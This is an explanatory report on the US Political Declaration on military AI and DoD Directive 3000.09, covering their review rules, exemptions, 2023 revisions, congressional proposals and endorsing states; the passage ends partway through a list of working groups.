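# The Political Declaration on Military AI and US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09

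## What are the Declaration and the US policies behind it?

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (the Declaration) is a non-binding statement of how armed forces should develop, deploy and use artificial intelligence (AI). The US State Department launched it in February 2023 and revised it that November. Much of it restates the US Department of Defense's (DoD's) own earlier policies. The oldest is DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems" (the Directive), which sets rules for weapons that can choose and attack targets on their own. DoD later added its AI Ethical Principles, five short commitments covering every use of AI in the department, and a Responsible AI strategy to put them into practice. Two presidential memoranda on AI in national security, NSM-25 and NSPM-11, came after the Declaration and changed related US policy.

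- **November 21, 2012:** Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of the Directive.
- **October 31, 2019:** A committee of outside advisers proposed five principles for military AI in the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*.
- **February 21, 2020:** The secretary of defense adopted a reworded version as the AI Ethical Principles.
- **June 2022:** DoD released the Responsible AI strategy.
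- **January 25, 2023:** DoD reissued the Directive. The new text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).
- **February 16, 2023:** The State Department launched the Declaration in The Hague, at a summit on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea organized.
- **November 2023:** The State Department issued the revised Declaration, with its first endorsing states.
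- **October 2024:** President Biden issued NSM-25, a date that Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) gives in an account of its replacement.
- **June 5, 2026:** President Trump rescinded NSM-25 and ordered an update of the Directive in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

Since September 2025 DoD has also used the name Department of War, so Trump's memorandum gives its orders to a "Secretary of War".

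### Legal force

The Directive is an internal DoD order. The office of the under secretary of defense for policy originated the 2023 text, and Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved it. The Directive applies to the military departments, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands, the defense agencies and every other part of DoD. It does not apply to the CIA or allied armies, which are outside DoD.

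DoD can rewrite the Directive without a vote in Congress. But the secretary of defense must now notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The secretary must also report each year, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 added a requirement to notify Congress of any waiver under the Directive.

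A presidential memorandum ranks one level higher, so a president can use one to order DoD to revise its own Directive. Trump addressed NSPM-11 to fifteen cabinet secretaries, agency heads and White House advisers, including the secretary of war, and it affects private companies through the contracts that those agencies sign. Its closing provisions rule out any enforceable right against the government, so outsiders cannot enforce it in court. The White House can also undo a memorandum easily, and it needed only one sentence to undo NSM-25 "and associated guidance."

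The Declaration is not legally binding on any state, including the United States. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, stress that it neither adds to nor changes endorsing states' obligations under international law. Of the two, only Steene, a DoD policy adviser, helped develop the text; Jenks is a legal adviser to the US Army. In keeping with its nonbinding status, the Declaration lists measures that states "should" take, followed by a shorter list of things the endorsing states "will" do, such as implementing the measures and releasing "appropriate information" about that work. A government that endorsed the Declaration and then ignored it would break a political promise but not a treaty, and it would still be bound by the law of armed conflict.

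The United States deliberately chose a non-binding declaration. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article for the American Society of International Law, places this choice in the context of the long-running UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. A clear majority of states there want a binding instrument, but the United States opposes one and the talks run by consensus. Non-binding guidance leaves armed forces room to adapt and implies that existing law is good enough. Campaigners for a treaty reject the second point. An official of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and saw it as an attempt to undermine a treaty.

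### The AI Ethical Principles

In its 2018 AI strategy, DoD promised principles for using AI lawfully and ethically. It asked the Defense Innovation Board, which advises DoD but does not speak for it, to propose them. Over 15 months, the Board held two public listening sessions at universities and three expert roundtables, collected almost 200 pages of public comments, and tested its draft in a classified "red team" session and a tabletop exercise. It released its proposal in October 2019, as Klare (2019) reported in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*. When DoD adopted the principles, it kept all five of the Board's headings but changed the wording under each. The adopted principles apply to both combat and noncombat uses, as DoD's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, noted in the U.S. Army's *DOD adopts 5 principles of artificial intelligence ethics*. The 2023 Directive reprints them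 in paragraph 1.2.f. The examples of programs below are hypothetical except where a source is named.

The first principle is **responsible**. DoD personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. If a program ranks intelligence reports by urgency, for example, an officer must answer for the decision to rely on that ranking and cannot blame a missed warning on a software error. The Board's version also made people responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems, but DoD dropped that word and added "care". The adopted text is therefore less clear about who answers for a terrible result when an officer has taken every reasonable care.

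To be **equitable**, DoD must take "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias". For example, a team building a face-matching tool for the gates of a base would compare its error rates across groups of people before installing it, and would fix the training data if the tool turned one group away more often. DoD's "minimize" is weaker than the Board's "avoid", but DoD's duty is broader because the Board's covered only bias that would inadvertently harm people. Steene and Jenks defend both "minimize" and "unintended" in their comments on the Declaration's bias measure, which comes from this principle. They argue that no one can eliminate unintended bias altogether, and that armed forces sometimes want a bias. Software that screens candidates for promotion, for instance, might favor language skills on purpose.

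**Traceable** means that "relevant personnel" must have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it was developed, and that its methods, data sources and documentation must be open to audit. For a model that predicts engine failures in helicopters, the program would record which maintenance logs were used in training and which version runs on which aircraft, so that an investigator could reconstruct how the model missed a failure. The Board had asked that "technical experts" have this understanding and had treated it as a question of how mature DoD's AI engineering was overall. DoD applies the requirement to the AI capabilities themselves, and the people who need to understand them may include operators and commanders. The requirement does not extend to the public, and Steene and Jenks state explicitly that the matching measure in the Declaration does not call for audits by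 anyone outside a state's defense establishment.

A **reliable** system has "explicit, well-defined uses", and DoD tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service. For example, testing an image classifier on ships in open water by day does not justify using it in a crowded harbor at night. DoD replaced the Board's word "robustness" with "effectiveness", which may be its most consequential edit. The White House has since defined robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Combat tends to push systems outside those conditions. DoD restored the idea for weapons in the 2023 Directive, which requires the military services to design AI in weapons to withstand real-world settings, adversarial attacks and spoofing (false signals meant to fool a sensor).

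The last principle is **governable**. DoD will build AI that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and will keep the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that misbehave. For example, a convoy of driverless supply trucks would need a working stop command and a safe default for any truck that loses its radio link. Steene and Jenks illustrate the corresponding measure of the Declaration with an automated case, in which AI-enabled monitoring on a space-launch vehicle can trigger self-destruction much faster than a person watching a screen. The Board's text had specified "human or automated" shutdown and singled out "escalatory" behavior, which could widen a conflict. DoD removed both phrases, so the principle does not settle whether a person must be able to switch the system off.

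DoD also changed the Board's "should" to "will" throughout. This turned advice into commitments, though several other edits gave the department more latitude in meeting them.

### The Responsible AI strategy

Phrases like "appropriate understanding" are too vague for an engineer to test a system against. The Board had recognized this problem, and its twelve recommendations included reliability benchmarks, better test methods for AI, and a scheme for sorting uses by risk so that the most dangerous would get the closest scrutiny. DoD set out "foundational tenets" for responsible AI in a May 2021 memorandum and published the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway in June 2022.

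The strategy runs to 47 pages, and FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022) lists its six tenets, each with goals, lines of effort and estimated timelines:

- governance, meaning who oversees AI inside DoD;
- warfighter trust, or whether the people who use a system have good grounds to rely on it;
- product and acquisition, which covers how DoD builds and buys AI;
- requirements validation, the stage at which DoD confirms what a system must be able to do;
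- the responsible AI ecosystem, DoD's work with allies, industry and universities;
- workforce.

Much of the early work was gathering experience. Each DoD component had a lead for responsible AI, and within a year the leads were to send their best use cases, along with failure modes and ways of reducing risk, to the chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, DoD's senior AI official. In the passage on "appropriate care" that Steene and Jenks quote, DoD also wants project teams to consider risks from the start while still developing AI at the pace the national defense strategy requires.

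The 2023 Directive divides the work of turning principles into tests among several Department of Defense (DoD) officials and the military services. The chief digital and artificial intelligence officer sets policy on what counts as a requirement and what makes it testable. That officer works with the under secretary for research and engineering to formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for implementing the principles and the strategy. The under secretary alone oversees the requirements for the parts of a weapon that contain no AI. The services design, build, and test the weapons, and DoD's director of operational test and evaluation judges whether the largest programs have met the standard.

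For the driverless trucks, a testable form of "governable" might require a truck to halt within ten meters of a stop command in 99 of 100 trials, half of them under radio jamming. Before certain autonomous weapons enter service, the Directive requires tests showing that engineers can reprogram them with "sufficient rapidity" to correct unintended behavior. Testers can measure that speed, but the Directive sets no threshold, and each program has to set its own. In January 2023, seven months after the strategy came out, DoD was still assigning officials to write testable requirements, so the work of turning principles into tests was probably far from finished.

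### AI and autonomy

The Declaration's title includes both "artificial intelligence" and "autonomy," which refer to different things. Steene and Jenks describe AI as a machine's ability to do work that would normally require human intelligence, such as spotting patterns or making predictions. They describe autonomy as a spectrum, involving a system that operates without further human intervention once someone has activated it.

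The Directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator, so a weapon can be autonomous without AI. For example, a ship's gun that fires at any object approaching above a set speed on a set heading meets this definition, even though it follows fixed rules and learns nothing. The Congressional Research Service observes that the Directive's categories depend mainly on the role of the human operator, not on how sophisticated the technology is. The distinction between autonomy and AI is less clear if AI is defined broadly enough. The Defense Innovation Board's definition included techniques DoD had used for 40 years, but the Board still held that some autonomous systems contain no AI.

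The Declaration covers some AI systems that the Directive does not. Its term for what it covers, "military AI capabilities", includes weapons, but Steene and Jenks also list decision support, intelligence analysis, payroll, accounting, recruitment and promotion. The Directive excludes every system that is not a weapon system, along with unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator guides by hand.

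| Example | Does the Directive apply? | Does the Declaration apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning software that screens staff for promotion | No | Yes |
| Unarmed surveillance drone with AI image recognition | No | Yes |
| AI tool that recommends targets to a headquarters | Only if it is part of a weapon system | Yes |
| Ship's gun that picks targets by fixed rules | Yes | Only if its software counts as AI |
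| Armed drone that uses AI to select and attack targets | Yes | Yes |

The Board noted in 2019 that the Directive did not address AI as such. When DoD reissued the Directive in 2023, it applied the AI Ethical Principles and the Responsible AI strategy to AI in weapons. For the armed drone in the last row, the Directive is also much more specific than the Declaration. The Declaration calls for effective oversight by senior officials, while the Directive names the officials and in most cases would require their approval before formal development of such a drone and again before fielding.

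## What does Directive 3000.09 require, and what changed in January 2023?

The Directive requires DoD to design every weapon it covers so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and each weapon must pass realistic tests. Some autonomous weapons also need senior review, in which three top officials must approve them before formal development and again before fielding. Whether a weapon needs this review depends mainly on whether a human selects its targets.

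### Three classes of weapon

The Department of Defense defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. As long as the operator decides what to attack, software can find and track possible targets, point them out, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the munition at the end of its flight. The class also includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on to a target after launch. Their crews must rely on tactics and procedures to make it likely that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on.

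Autonomous weapons select their own targets. One subset, operator-supervised autonomous weapons, will fire if the operator does nothing, but the operator can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on what counts as a specific target group. The 2023 version defines this as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flotilla. The definition excludes general classes of targets and types, such as one model of tank. The 2012 version used the phrase without defining it, so a program office could have argued that an operator who chose a model of tank had selected a target group.

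The Directive's exclusions include mines, cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms, so it covers a surveillance drone only if the drone is armed.

### Senior review

Before formal development, a weapon needs approval from the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, it needs approval again, this time from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman.

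For the largest programs, formal development begins at "Milestone B", the decision to start engineering a weapon for production. For others, it begins after a preliminary design review. Early research therefore does not need senior review. Fielding means putting a weapon into operational use by any route, so even a prototype needs approval before a unit takes it into combat. Tests and exercises do not count as fielding.

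At each stage the officials must verify seven things, which the table groups by subject.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that they can exercise it and use the weapon lawfully and with care |
| Limits on engagements | The weapon keeps to the time and area its commander intended, or else stops or gets further operator input | No separate check |
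| Risks to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for them | No separate check |
| Failures and tampering | The design minimizes their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, along with monitoring for changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including possible enemy action | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough |
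| Training and controls | No separate check | Operators have adequate training (one check) and understandable controls (another) |
| AI policies | Plans exist to follow the AI Ethical Principles and the Responsible AI strategy | The use of AI will follow them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

The officials can approve a weapon that still carries some risk. In the Directive's glossary, minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". A later version needs both reviews again if it falls outside what the officials approved because its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially.

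### Exemptions and the waiver

Four kinds of weapon skip senior review and go through DoD's ordinary approval process:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with personnel, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only materiel (equipment) as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations, again selecting only materiel;
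- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, such as some forms of electronic jamming.

Exempt weapons must still meet the general standards for human judgment, testing, training and legal review. DoD's acquisition rules must require programs to document why a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. Commanders need senior approval to use the weapon in a way that falls outside its exemption.

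The 2023 Directive includes a flow chart to help programs apply these rules. It starts with four yes-or-no questions, and a yes to any of them exempts the weapon from the senior review. One question covers both weapons that fall within an earlier approval and weapons intended only for semi-autonomous use. The other three match the remaining exemptions. A fifth question, after the review, is whether the officials approved the weapon. If they did not, DoD may not develop or field it.

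Suppose a destroyer has a gun that detects incoming missiles and shoots them down by itself while a sailor watches, ready to stop it. No earlier approval covers the gun, and it is not semi-autonomous, because it selects the missiles. It is still exempt from senior review because an operator supervises it, it defends a crewed ship against a time-critical attack, and its targets are materiel. The Navy would need senior review to run the gun with no one able to intervene.

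A similar gun that guards the perimeter of a base and selects people as targets would still need senior review, even if a soldier supervised it and could stop it at any moment. Both defensive exemptions cover only materiel targets, and the exemption for non-lethal force does not apply to bullets. If the soldier selected each person and the gun only tracked and aimed, the gun would be semi-autonomous and would not need the review. The materiel limit concerns what the weapon selects, so an exempt weapon could apparently still shoot at an attacking aircraft with a pilot inside.

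A loitering munition circles over an area until its seeker finds a target, then dives into it. If an operator launches one to attack any tank of a given model, the munition is autonomous because the operator has chosen a type of target rather than a specific target group. It needs senior review because it is also lethal and is not defending anything. Sending the munition against a particular formation of tanks would be a semi-autonomous use, but it would still need senior review if it kept a mode for attacking any tank of that model.

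In cases of "urgent military need", the vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The Directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver can last.

### From 2012 to 2023

The Department of Defense kept the basic structure of its 2012 policy, including the two rounds of approval and the standard of appropriate human judgment. The main changes are these:

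| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Not mentioned | AI in weapons must follow the AI Ethical Principles and the Responsible AI strategy |
| Help for reviewers and programs | No working group or flow chart | Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group and a flow chart |
| Supervised defense of crewed platforms and bases | Exempt, except for "selecting humans as targets" | Exempt against materiel; the weapon can be located away from the base or platform |
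| Supervised defense of uncrewed vehicles | Needs senior review | Exempt against materiel |
| Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms that lose communications | Must not select and engage new targets | No specific rule |
| Legal review under a waiver | Still required | No stated exception |
| Person using the weapon | "Human operator" | "Operator" |

The working group includes staff from DoD's policy, acquisition, research, legal, AI and testing offices, and from the Joint Staff. It supports the senior officials during a review, and the military services can ask it whether a weapon needs a review.

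The 2023 directive shortened "human operator" to "operator", which changes little because both versions define an operator as a person. DoD still could not meet the requirements by having one piece of software supervise another.

The deletions about lost communications and legal review are more substantial, although other provisions have some of the same effects. If DoD intended a drone to start choosing its own targets after losing its radio link, the drone would have an autonomous mode and would need senior review. But the directive no longer contains an explicit instruction to engineers about how a semi-autonomous weapon must behave when the link fails. The military services must still conduct legal reviews under a separate paragraph that the waiver does not mention, but after a waiver, the senior officials would no longer have to verify that a legal review had taken place.

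### Clarification or loosening?

On January 30, 2023, an unnamed DoD official explained the new wording to civil society groups. Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, published an account of the briefing that included its own criticism. The official presented several edits as matters of style or precision, saying, for example, that DoD had changed "shall" to "will" because its style guide forbids "shall". The official also said DoD had removed references to "control" for "technical accuracy" and because people had asked how control differed from judgment.

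Human Rights Watch objected to the deletion of references to "control", a word that in its view covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to restrain a weapon. But most of the deleted references concerned "loss of control", often to unauthorized parties. The 2023 version still addresses this danger, which it describes as interference by such parties. It also still requires operators of semi-autonomous weapons to retain "control" over the selection of targets.

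Human Rights Watch also objected to a change in the definition of an unintended engagement. The 2012 directive defined it as a use of force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not mean to target, and the 2023 version replaced that phrase with "against". The group feared that DoD would no longer try to prevent indirect harm, such as damage to infrastructure that civilians depend on. The official said the aim was to broaden the definition. Both versions also include unacceptable collateral damage, so indirect harm can still count as an unintended engagement.

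The group's criticism of "sufficient confidence" is stronger. The 2012 version required DoD's testing and training measures to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected and were robust, while the 2023 version requires them to "provide sufficient confidence" of this. The new wording is more accurate, because no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in combat, but someone now has to decide how much confidence is enough. The Directive makes the research under secretary responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" but contains none itself.

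Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, argues that DoD revised the directive to make it clearer, because people both outside and inside the department had misread the 2012 version. Human Rights Watch had called it a "moratorium" on fully autonomous weapons, and some DoD leaders had treated the senior review as a barrier to building them. Kahn says the policy neither prohibits nor permits any particular type of weapon and only identifies which ones need extra scrutiny. The flow chart, the working group and the separation of AI from autonomy all fit this explanation. So does the rule that an existing weapon needs review if DoD adds autonomous functions to it. The new exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles fits less well, because it removes a review that the 2012 version required.

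The larger disagreement, which clearer wording could not have settled, is about whether to ban some weapons outright. Human Rights Watch wants to ban weapons that select and engage targets without "meaningful human control", and autonomous weapons that target people. The Directive allows DoD to approve either kind, and to waive the review in an emergency. Kahn replies that calls for outright bans tend to conflate different technologies, miss the most common military uses of autonomy, and leave loopholes for states that want to build the weapons anyway.

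### The "human in the loop"

The Directive does not require a "human in the loop", and the phrase does not appear in the 2012 or 2023 version. People often say the Directive requires one, including a DoD official who told NOTUS in June 2026 that under the Directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

The Congressional Research Service explains the Directive's classes of weapon by the human's role. A semi-autonomous weapon has a human "in the loop", who selects the targets. A supervised autonomous weapon has a human "on the loop", who can halt an attack. Other autonomous weapons leave the human "out of the loop". The Directive does not require a human in the loop, since it includes a procedure for approving weapons of this last kind.

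The Directive instead requires appropriate human judgment, which does not mean manual control of the weapon. The Congressional Research Service describes it as broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. It also quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a "flexible term", with no single level of judgment suited to every situation. For the loitering munition, a commander might judge that only enemy tanks are in the area, set the boundaries of the search and order the launch. DoD could accept this as appropriate judgment even though no person would choose which tank to hit. The official's statement would be closer to the truth if "in the loop" referred only to the commander's decision to launch, but the term doesn't usually mean that.

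### Weapons that have gone through the review

Little public information exists about how the DoD has applied the Directive. In 2019 a DoD spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review, according to a press report that Human Rights Watch cites. At the January 2023 briefing, the DoD official said staff were constantly discussing how weapons fell under the Directive but declined to comment on individual systems. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing or had developed lethal autonomous weapons.

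Apparently, no weapon entered the senior review for at least the first six years, so the review stopped none. This may be only because the weapons DoD was building then were semi-autonomous or otherwise exempt. The years since 2019 are harder to judge, because DoD could have approved or rejected weapons, or waived the review, without announcing it.

### Congress and the undefined standard

Congress has begun to address this secrecy. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, reproduced in AGORA, gives the secretary of defense 30 days to report a waiver to the defense committees. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reasons for the waiver and state how long it should last. It must be unclassified, though DoD may add a classified annex. The law also covers "any successor directive", so the requirement would still apply if DoD replaced the Directive, which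 President Trump ordered it to update in June 2026.

This law does not define appropriate human judgment. The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the authorization act for fiscal year 2027, which it finished marking up on June 10, 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the existing senior review into law. DoD could then no longer abolish the review by rewriting its own policy. Weapons would have to:

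- allow human supervision and a way to intervene or end an attack;
- include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control;
- give controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection;
- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and DoD policy.

The draft would also create a repository for failures and near misses, and ban the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee still urged DoD to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology. DoD's operational test office would have to check that the weapons work as expected, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

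NOTUS reports that the draft still does not explain what human judgment would look like. The criticism is fair, since most of the list describes features of the machine. A weapon could have a stop button and excellent records while its operator had only two seconds to understand an attack. Even so, the draft's supervision requirement appears stricter than the current Directive, which allows DoD to approve autonomous weapons that no one can stop after launch. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 update, told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by legislating on the central role of humans in decisions to use force.

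Other commentators want to change the definitions themselves. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that they should be updated because no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

The Senate provisions are not yet law. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's bill in July 2026 over the war in Iran, and the House passed its own version 216 to 212 a week later, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step toward combining the defense bill with stopgap government funding, which Congress needs by December 11. Thune said the defense bill had "come together" enough to pass (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). Negotiators had not released the deal's text by then, so it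 was unclear whether the autonomous weapons provisions would survive.

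## Which parts of the Declaration came from US policy, and what have other states done with it?

Nearly all of the Declaration's ten measures closely resemble existing DoD policy, and they draw more on the AI Ethical Principles than on the Directive. By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed the Declaration, including the United States. Since January 2025, the United States has voted against a UN resolution on military AI and has not joined a similar declaration made in Spain.

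### The ten measures and their sources

Sasha Baker, then DoD's policy chief, said that the Declaration "builds on" the department's AI principles and its policies on autonomy in weapons (Vergun, 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*). Steene and Jenks name specific US documents for four of the Declaration's measures. The evidence for the other six comes from comparing the November text, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, with the Directive and with the principles as given in the department's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*.

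In the table, "documented" means that Steene and Jenks name the source, and "inferred" means that the link rests on similar content or wording.

| Measure | Closest US source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A. Armed forces adopt and implement these principles | DoD's adoption of its own principles in 2020 | Inferred from similar content only |
| B. Legal reviews and other steps to comply with international law | DoD Directive 2311.01, on the law of war program | Documented |
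| C. Senior officials oversee high-consequence uses | The Directive's senior review | Documented, as an example |
| D. Proactive steps to minimize unintended bias | "Equitable" | Documented |
| E. Relevant personnel exercise appropriate care | Responsible AI strategy; also "Responsible" and the Directive | Strategy documented, others inferred |
| F. Defense personnel can understand and audit how a system was developed | "Traceable"; also the Directive's design rules | Inferred from wording |
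| G. Users and approvers understand a system's capabilities and limitations | The Directive's training rules | Inferred from wording |
| H. Explicit, well-defined uses | "Reliable" and "Governable" | Inferred from wording |
| I. Rigorous testing across the life cycle | "Reliable"; Section 3 of the Directive | Inferred from wording |
| J. Safeguards against failures | "Governable" | Inferred from wording |

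The documented links between US policy and the Declaration vary in strength. Steene and Jenks state that measure D is based on the "Equitable" principle, but they offer the Directive's senior review only as an example of the oversight that measure C calls for. For measure E, they quote the Responsible AI strategy's explanation of "appropriate care", a phrase the Directive also uses for anyone who authorizes, directs or operates a weapon.

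Some of the inferred links are about as convincing as the one for D, because whole phrases match. F lists the same four things as "Traceable", in the same order: methodologies, data sources, design procedures and documentation. H takes "explicit, well-defined uses" from "Reliable" and the idea of engineering a system to fulfill its "intended functions" from "Governable".

Measure I of the Declaration combines the "Reliable" principle with a phrase from the Directive. Section 3 of the Directive requires testers to check, after any later change to a weapon, that "critical safety features have not been degraded". The Declaration repeats those words but applies them to AI that keeps learning or updating itself, whether or not it is in a weapon.

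G is more loosely linked to the Directive. The Directive requires training so that operators and commanders understand the "capabilities, and limitations" of a weapon's autonomy. G extends this to people who use or approve any military AI. It also adds a warning, absent from the Directive, about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much and approve its recommendations without thinking.

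Some phrases may have reached the Declaration through NATO, which adopted its own principles for military AI in October 2021. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* describes those principles as substantially similar to DoD's. The February 2023 text used DoD's phrase "deliberate steps" for action against bias, but the November text used NATO's "proactive steps". Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, takes the new word as a sign that states should fix bias before it appears. A simpler explanation is that negotiators chose language that many of the governments had already accepted.

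### What the Declaration leaves out

The parts of the Directive that make it enforceable inside DoD are mostly missing from the Declaration:

- **The definition of an autonomous weapon system.** The Declaration describes autonomy as a spectrum and does not say where on it a weapon becomes autonomous.
- **The two-stage approval.** C calls for oversight of development and deployment but names no officials and no point at which they must approve a system.
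- **The exemptions.** No type of weapon is exempt from C, which covers any "high-consequence" use of AI.
- **The central standard.** The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" does not appear.

Suppose an endorsing state builds a loitering munition that uses AI to find and attack any tank of a given model. In the United States, this weapon would need two senior reviews unless DoD waived them. Under the Declaration, the state's senior officials should oversee the program "effectively and appropriately", but the state decides who those officials are and whether they can stop it. A yearly briefing to the defense minister might be enough. But the Declaration's oversight provision (C) is broader in scope than the Directive, because it is not limited to weapon systems.

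Some of these omissions were probably unavoidable. Other countries do not have DoD's offices, and there is less need to define an autonomous weapon in a text that also covers payroll software. Madeline Mortelmans, a senior DoD official, said the United States was not trying to impose its standards on countries with different institutions, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024).

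This does not explain every omission. The Declaration also lacks two of the Directive's rules that any armed force could adopt without copying DoD's bureaucracy: the limits on the time and area of an engagement, and the requirement that relevant personnel be able to explain the technology as well as audit it.

### The February and November versions

*State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, in Inside Unmanned Systems, lists all twelve practices in the February text. The negotiators deleted the one on nuclear weapons, moved the one on continued discussions to the closing commitments, and reworded most of the remaining ten.

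| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Human control of all actions critical to decisions on their use | No mention |
| Human judgment | Appropriate care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment" | Appropriate care |
| Exports | Discussions should cover how to apply the practices to exports | No mention |
| National principles | Adopt, publish and implement them | Adopt and implement the Declaration's principles |
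| International law | "Effective steps" so that AI will "only" be used lawfully | "Appropriate steps", without "only"; states should also consider using AI to protect civilians |
| Audits | Auditable methods and data | Methods and data that defense personnel can understand and audit |
| Shutting systems down | States should build in the ability | One example of an appropriate safeguard |
| Automation bias | No mention | Training should reduce the risk |

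The United States, Britain and France had already made the commitment in the nuclear clause in 2022, at a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The clause did not come from DoD's AI policies. Depp, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, reports that many of the endorsing states were reluctant to agree to limits on nuclear weapons because they thought doing so would legitimize the weapons. He did not expect the clause's deletion to affect US policy much, because the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review contained a similar commitment. But he considered the deletion a real loss, and suggested that the United States pursue the commitment with the other permanent members of the UN Security Council.

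Neither Depp nor Steene and Jenks explain why the reference to human judgment disappeared. The February version did not include the words "over the use of force", so it never quite matched the Directive's standard. The November text keeps some of the idea, calling for "context-informed judgments" by users and a "responsible human chain of command and control". But a state can now follow measure E without deciding how much human judgment a given system needs.

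Depp considers the other changes either improvements or very minor. Some are clearly improvements, such as the added reference to automation bias, but the new wording on shutdown is harder to dismiss. Under the February version, states were to build AI that they could disengage or deactivate. In the November version, this is only an example of a safeguard, so a state could choose a different one. Steene and Jenks argue that safeguards should match the seriousness of a possible failure. That is reasonable for accounting software, but the earlier wording set a clearer requirement for armed drones.

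The closing list still commits endorsing states to "pursue continued discussions" and to promote the measures to other countries, although Depp also says that the negotiators abandoned the commitment to further discussions. The negotiators removed only the sentence about exports.

### Endorsing states and working groups

For more than eight months after the launch, no other state publicly endorsed the Declaration. On November 1, 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had done so. The total reached 47 later that month and 51 in January 2024, including every member of the European Union, according to the European Leadership Network. Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports 54 endorsing states by the first plenary meeting, in March 2024. Some accounts give 53 because they leave out the United States. More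 states may have joined since.

More than half of the endorsing states are European, but the group extends well beyond NATO. Breaking Defense's *40-plus countries convening next week to thrash out ‘responsible AI’* (2024) lists Japan, Singapore, Bahrain, Ukraine, Liberia, Libya and Malawi as endorsers. China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, India and most Arab and Muslim-majority countries had not endorsed the Declaration by then. Depp also names Israel, Pakistan, the Philippines and Norway as non-endorsers, and urges the United States to prioritize the last two. He warns that a declaration among governments that already agree does little to change behavior.

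The plenary took place on March 19 and 20 at the University of Maryland, behind closed doors. It drew 161 participants from 60 countries, of which 46 had endorsed the Declaration and 14 came as observers. The agenda relied heavily on DoD's work, and the architect of its online Responsible AI Toolkit walked delegates through it. The endorsing states set up three working groups:

- **Assurance**, led by the United States and Bahrain, covers well-defined uses, testing and safeguards (measures H to J).
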